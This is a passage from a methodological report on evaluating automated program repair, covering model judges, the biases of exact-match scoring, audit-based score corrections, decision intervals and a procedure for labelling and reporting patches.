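| Judge accepted | 41 | 22 |
| Judge rejected | 3 | 49 |

The judge agreed with people on 90 of the 115 patches (78%), a kappa of 0.57. On the 81 patches where the three reviewers had agreed from the start, it matched them 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. Its rejections were much more reliable than its acceptances: only 3 of the 52 patches it rejected were valid, while 22 of the 63 it accepted were not. An evaluator could therefore use it to discard bad patches before human review. Using its acceptances as the final score would overstate correctness here, because it accepted 55% of the patches and people accepted 38%.

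Without the human corrections to the rubrics, kappa fell to 0.38 and the judge accepted only about two-thirds of the valid patches, because the draft rubrics were too strict. Giving the judge the reference fix instead of a rubric is the easiest setup, but in this study it produced a kappa of 0.39, much lower than with a corrected rubric.

Shi and colleagues then ran the judge on all 504 patches that had passed the test for their bug, and it rejected 219. In five cases its explanation mentioned compilation errors, although the patches had compiled and passed. The rubric required a new dependency that those patches didn't need.

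### Other results on judges from 2026

A model judge in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of operating-system kernel crashes, agreed with manual comparisons about 90% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of accepted patches that are correct with the share of correct patches it accepts, was 83%. Some of the agents' patches stopped a crash by setting a variable to a valid value when they should have returned an error code, which hid the fault from the rest of the system.

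*Agentic Interpretation* describes a system designed to limit how much a verdict depends on a model's opinion. The model collects evidence about a patch, but fixed rules decide whether that evidence is enough for a verdict. This is weaker than a formal proof, but it can be applied to ordinary code.

A judge's errors can also depend on the source of the patches. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) studies how these errors change from one version of an agent to the next. Suppose two versions each fix 50 of 100 bugs, and a judge accepts every correct patch. If it also accepts 10% of the older version's wrong patches and 20% of the newer version's, their scores will be 55 and 60, even though the newer version fixes no more bugs. Using the same judge for both versions doesn't prevent this.

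The study audits its judges with another model that receives more information than they do, including the reference fix and the maintainers' tests. Its instructions allow a correct candidate to differ from the reference and require a probability instead of a yes or no. The prompt truncates any candidate patch longer than 40,000 characters, so a fault near the end of a very long patch could escape the audit too.

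## Comparing models and reporting the result

Exact match can score many individual patches wrongly and still rank models in the right order. Whether the ranking is right depends on how often each model's correct patches match the reference fix.

### When exact match ranks models correctly

Suppose a model submits one candidate for each bug. Let *p* be the share of its patches that are correct, *s* the share of those correct patches that match the reference, and *f* the share of its incorrect patches that match. Adding the matches from correct and incorrect patches gives:

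$$\text{score}=p\,s+(1-p)\,f$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same relationship to language models used as judges. The usual correction comes from Rogan and Gladen, who worked out in 1978 how to use an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a condition is.

If *s* and *f* are the same for every model, the score equals *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*. As long as *s* is larger than *f*, exact match ranks the models correctly by their share of correct patches, but it shrinks the gaps between them. With *s* at 50% and *f* at zero, a 10-point lead in correct patches becomes a 5-point lead in exact match.

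The ranking can go wrong when *s* differs between models. In this invented example, *f* is zero, which is roughly true of exact match when the reference fixes are sound:

| Model | Correct patches (*p*) | Correct patches that match (*s*) | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 40% |

Model A produces 1.2 times as many correct patches as model B but scores 10 points lower on exact match. B's correct patches are 1.6 times as likely to match the reference patch. When *f* is zero, exact match ranks A above B only if the first ratio is larger than the second.

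Silva and colleagues found a similar reversal on HumanEval-Java. Reviewers judged that GPT-4 had correctly repaired 116 bugs and RepairLLaMA 109, but by exact match the counts were 64 for GPT-4 and 75 for RepairLLaMA. On Defects4J, RepairLLaMA came first by both measures, with twice as many correct repairs as GPT-4 (144 against 72) and 2.6 times as many exact matches. The HumanEval-Java reversal is less secure than these counts suggest, because Nafis found that correcting for test-harness errors would cut GPT-4's lead in correct repairs from seven bugs to three.

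### Training on house style

Training a model on developers' past fixes can raise *p*, *s* or both. The model may learn to repair more bugs, and it also learns which functions and layouts the developers prefer, so its correct patches match the reference more often.

Silva and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B by the same method as RepairLLaMA. Its exact matches on HumanEval-Java rose from 68 to 99 bugs (46%), while its correct repairs rose from 110 to 124 (13%). For CodeLlama, a different training method raised exact matches from 71 to 74 but lowered correct repairs from 103 to 100, although changes that small could be due to chance.

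Maddila and colleagues give an example from Meta, where much of the code is in Hack, a language that grew out of PHP. A reviewer asked an engineer to check whether a dictionary contained a certain key and set a value if it didn't. GPT-4o's patch worked but called an outdated PHP function. A Llama model trained on Meta's code used the Hack function `C\contains_key`, and another version, trained on more review comments, used the shorter `??` operator. If the engineer had written the `??` version, exact match could have accepted only that one. Some of this preference is reasonable because the Hack function is faster, but the preference has nothing to do with whether the patch works.

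### Meta's test scores and production results

Maddila and colleagues scored three models on 206 test cases and then used each one in Meta's code-review system. Their results show whether the exact-match ranking stayed the same when working engineers used the models.

| Model | Exact match on test cases | Actionable comments whose patch was applied | Displayed patches that were applied |
|---|---|---|---|
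| GPT-4o | 59.22% | 10.53% | 21.27% |
| Llama trained on 2,900 review comments | 63.11% | 16.13% | 27.55% |
| Llama trained on 64,000 review comments | 67.96% | 19.75% | 28.74% |

The introduction of Meta's paper says that engineers accepted GPT-4o's patches 13% of the time, but the results table gives 10.53%. The table is the better source, because the paper reports that the best model, at 19.75%, gained 9.22 points over GPT-4o, which matches 10.53%.

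The models ranked in the same order on all three measures, but exact match was a poor guide to the other figures. In relative terms, the highest-ranked model scored 15% above the lowest on exact match and 88% above it on the share of actionable comments whose patch was applied.

The agreement on order is also fairly weak evidence. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so an unrelated measure would agree one time in six. On the test cases, the best model matched 140 fixes and GPT-4o matched 122, a gap of 8.7 percentage points. If the two results came from separate samples, the margin of error on that gap would be about 9.3 points. A case-by-case comparison would probably reduce the margin of error, but the published totals don't allow one.

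In production, the models ran one after another between late 2024 and March 2025, so other changes at Meta could have affected the results. GPT-4o's rate is somewhat reassuring because it hardly moved between two successive trials (10.71% and 10.53%), even though Meta changed how it displayed the patches in between.

### Why the lower bound does not carry over to production

Maddila and colleagues describe exact match as a lower bound on the accuracy of the patches. That is reasonable for the 206 test cases, but it doesn't mean that engineers will apply at least 59% of GPT-4o's patches. Several things differ in production:

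- Senior engineers had selected the test cases. They kept only comments that needed a code change, gave clear instructions and had led to a patch that dealt with them. In production, GPT-4o decided which comments were actionable. In a check on 240 labelled comments, about 19% of those it called actionable were not.
- The system displayed a patch only if it passed the automatic checks or the reviewer approved it. The two application rates imply that it displayed a patch for about 50% of actionable comments with GPT-4o, 59% with the first Llama model and 69% with the second.
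- Engineers could ignore a correct patch and write their own, or apply a patch that later turned out to be wrong.
- Some engineers copied the patch into their editor instead of clicking "Accept". The system counted these cases only if it found the same code at the same line numbers in the final version, so it missed patches that an engineer had moved or edited.

This way of counting copied patches is also a form of exact match. It may favour models that write in Meta's style, because engineers have less reason to rename or rearrange those models' code. The production figures are therefore not a fully independent test of the exact-match ranking.

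### Correcting a score by auditing rejected patches

An evaluator can estimate the share of correct patches by reviewing some of the patches that exact match rejects. Suppose a model submits 300 patches, one per bug, and 90 match the reference. Reviewers examine 100 of the other 210, chosen at random, and find 20 correct. If the same share of all 210 is correct, the estimate is:

$$\frac{90+210\times\frac{20}{100}}{300}=\frac{132}{300}=44\%$$

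The exact-match score of 30% was therefore 14 points too low.

For these 300 patches, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way. It is fairly small because the reviewers have seen almost half of the patches that didn't match. For the model's performance on other bugs of the same kind, the margin is about 7 points, because the 300 bugs are only a sample. That gives a range of roughly 37% to 51%.

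The calculation assumes that the matching patches are correct and that the reviewers make no mistakes. If the reviewers wrongly accept 5% of incorrect patches, the true share of correct patches among the non-matches is (20 − 5)/(100 − 5), or about 16%, and the overall estimate falls to 41%.

Choosing the patches at random matters even more. If the reviewers had picked the 100 that looked most promising, their 20% acceptance rate would be a poor estimate of the rate among the other 110. The evaluator would know only that at least 110 of the 300 patches were correct (the 90 matches and the 20 that reviewers accepted) and at most 220, a range of 37% to 73%.

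Tests can reduce the reviewers' work. If sound tests reliably fail 130 of the 210 non-matches, reviewers can read all of the remaining 80 and need no estimate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general correction for judges that also accept wrong answers. Its margin of error includes the uncertainty from both the scored answers and the human-labelled sample. When a judge accepts no wrong answers, the correction simplifies to dividing the score by *s*. In the example, *s* is 90/132, or 68%, so the corrected score is again 30% divided by 68%, or 44%.

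### Why each model needs its own audit

A value of *s* measured by auditing one model may not be valid for correcting the scores of others. Lee and colleagues show that a correction can carry over to new answers if the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. Exact match often breaks that condition, because its error rate also depends on the model's coding style.

In the earlier example of the invented models A and B, an audit of A would show that *s* is 50%. Dividing both scores by 50% gives 60% for A, which is right, and 80% for B, whose true figure is 50%. The correction doubles B's false lead from 10 points to 20.

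Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data judged by a language model instead of by exact match. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction shared between the two models put it 33 points behind. Applying the same formula to each model separately removed Qwen's false lead, but it placed Gemma anywhere from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, a range too wide to be useful. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, which no correction formula can fix.

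*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) also limits such corrections to cases where the human-labelled sample is large enough and represents the answers being scored. An evaluator comparing two repair models should therefore draw a random sample from each model's rejected patches and mix the two samples so that reviewers don't know which model wrote which patch.

### When missing labels decide the winner

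An audit gives an estimate, but sometimes the existing labels are enough to determine which system is better. Nafis calculates the lowest and highest possible difference between two systems by considering every possible label for the unlabelled patches. He calls this range the *decision interval*. If the whole range is on one side of zero, the comparison is "decided" because the missing labels cannot change the winner. Otherwise it is "open".

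His example has two systems that each submit one patch for four bugs:

| Bug | System A's patch | System B's patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | matches the reference fix | failed a test |
| 2 | the same patch as B's | the same patch as A's |
| 3 | patch *a*, which passed but has no review | failed a test |
| 4 | failed a test | patch *b*, which passed but has no review |

Let *a* be 1 if patch *a* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and likewise for *b*. Bug 2 can't separate the systems, because they submitted the same patch. A's lead is therefore:

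$$\frac{1+a-b}{4}$$

A's lead is zero if *a* is wrong and *b* is correct, and 50 percentage points if *a* is correct and *b* is wrong. The range includes a tie, so the comparison is undecided. Evaluators who follow the usual practice of counting both unreviewed patches as wrong would report a 25-point win for A. Counting both as correct gives the same result, so trying both conventions wouldn't reveal that the models might be tied.

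The example also shows that *b* is the more useful patch to test. If a new test shows that *b* is wrong, A leads by at least 25 points, which decides the comparison. If a test shows instead that *a* is wrong, A's lead is between 0 and 25 points, which does not settle which model is better.

Without bug 1, A's lead would be (*a* − *b*)/3, and testing alone could not show which system is better. Tests can only show that a patch is wrong, and if both patches fail, the systems tie. One system wins only if its patch is correct and the other's is wrong, and showing that a patch is correct requires a review or a proof.

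The same reasoning works for any number of bugs. Let *N* be the number of bugs and *W* the number of patches known to be correct for A minus the number for B. Let *U<sub>A</sub>* and *U<sub>B</sub>* be the numbers of unlabelled patches that only A or only B submitted. Then:

$$\frac{W-U_B}{N}\;\le\;\text{A's lead}\;\le\;\frac{W+U_A}{N}$$

Failed tests reduce *U<sub>A</sub>* and *U<sub>B</sub>* but leave *W* unchanged. If *W* is zero, the range includes zero however many patches fail. An evaluator can check whether *W* is zero before running any tests.

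### A comparison that testing could not settle

Nafis learned this from his own experiments on Defects4J. He compared a program that selects one patch per bug from the candidates of 14 model configurations with always taking the top candidate of the best single configuration. With the released labels, the selector's lead was somewhere between −1.23 and +2.25 points. If every unlabelled patch was wrong, the two methods tied.

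He ran three rounds of tests, using 34.7 container-hours (hours of running time in an isolated software environment). He re-ran existing candidates in two rounds and used newly generated tests in the third. The tests exposed many wrong patches but couldn't settle this comparison, because the result stayed tied at zero.

His re-run of disguised copies of the developer's fix took 0.8 hours and settled the question. It had exposed false failures in the released data, and withdrawing them changed eight groups of identical patches from unknown to correct. The selector's lead was then between 1.23 and 1.64 points.

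That result is decided, but narrowly. Nafis also counts how many wrong labels it would take to make each comparison undecided again, and six would be enough for this one. He compared the selector with 16 alternatives in all, and the released labels alone decided 12 of those comparisons. Making any of the 12 undecided would take at least 29 wrong labels. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* does a similar count for a different kind of evaluation and finds that changing 7 of 600 labels would erase one of the differences it reports.

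Nafis also checked 23 model comparisons that Silva and colleagues had published. Missing labels could not change the winner in 22 of them. The exception was GPT-4's lead over RepairLLaMA on HumanEval-Java, the same comparison that exact match reverses.

The decision interval applies only to the bugs and patches in the study. A paired test such as McNemar's is commonly used to assess whether the winner would also win on other bugs. The test uses only the bugs that one model fixed and the other didn't. Silva and colleagues used it to compare RepairLLaMA with a version that marked the buggy lines differently. RepairLLaMA fixed 144 Defects4J bugs and the other version fixed 139, but the p-value was about 0.545. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear more than half the time. Small gaps between leading systems are often this uncertain. Nafis cites a study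 in which paired tests found no significant difference between any neighbouring pair among the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified.

### A procedure for labelling patches

An evaluator can label a set of generated patches in this order. The early steps take little effort and leave fewer patches for people to read.

1. Before looking at any results, write down what counts as correct, which differences the comparison will ignore, and how many candidates each model may submit.
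2. Apply every candidate to the original code. Mark patches that don't apply, and patches that change nothing, as incorrect, and count them separately.
3. Group candidates for the same bug that are identical after normalisation, so that each group needs only one label.
4. Compare each group with the reference fix. Label matches correct, unless the reference is known to be faulty or covers only part of the repair.
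5. If tests are available, run them on the buggy code, the reference fix and the candidates, and repeat the run. Use only tests that the reference passes both times. At least one must fail on the buggy code.
6. Check how often the harness fails each model's copies of the reference fix. If any fail, find out why before trusting the other failures.
7. Label a candidate incorrect if it repeatedly fails a test that checks something the task requires. Leave candidates that pass without matching as unknown.
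8. Have at least two people review the unknown patches, using a written rubric and without knowing which model wrote each patch. Let them answer "uncertain". If there are too many patches to read, draw a random sample for each model.
9. Calculate the decision interval for each pair of models. If a comparison is open, look for the unlabelled patches that could settle it, and check whether they need a test or a review.

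For a dataset without tests, such as Big-Vul, the evaluator skips steps 5 to 7 and reviews a random sample of all the patches that didn't match. If there are tests, it is also worth reviewing a few patches that failed them, in case the tests were too strict.

### What to report

Wu and colleagues propose a minimum record for repair results, based on their review of 33 studies. It covers what the model saw, how it produced its candidates, which tests ran and how reviewers reached their verdicts. Combined with the checks that Nafis and Fiedler recommend, it suggests that a paper using exact match should report:

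- the model version, its training cutoff if known, and any tests or feedback it saw while writing the patch
- the code compared, the normalisation, the number of candidates per bug and the rule for choosing among them
- the number of bugs at the start and the number left after each exclusion
- separate counts of patches that matched, failed to apply, failed to build, failed a test, timed out or passed without matching
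- for each model, how many copies of the reference fix the harness recorded as failing
- who reviewed the patches, how often they agreed before discussion, and how many patches remain uncertain
- for each model, the audit's sample size, the estimated share of correct patches and the margin of error
- for each comparison, whether it is decided or open, how many wrong labels would reopen it, and the result of a paired test
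- the computing time and reviewing time that the evaluation took
- the patches themselves, with their labels, so that others can check them

For the audited model in the earlier example, the main result could read: "The model generated one patch per bug, and 90 of the 300 patches (30%) matched the reference fix when we compared tokens and ignored comments. Reviewers accepted 20 of 100 randomly chosen non-matching patches and did not review the other 110. We estimate that 44% of the model's patches are correct (95% interval 37% to 51% for similar bugs)."
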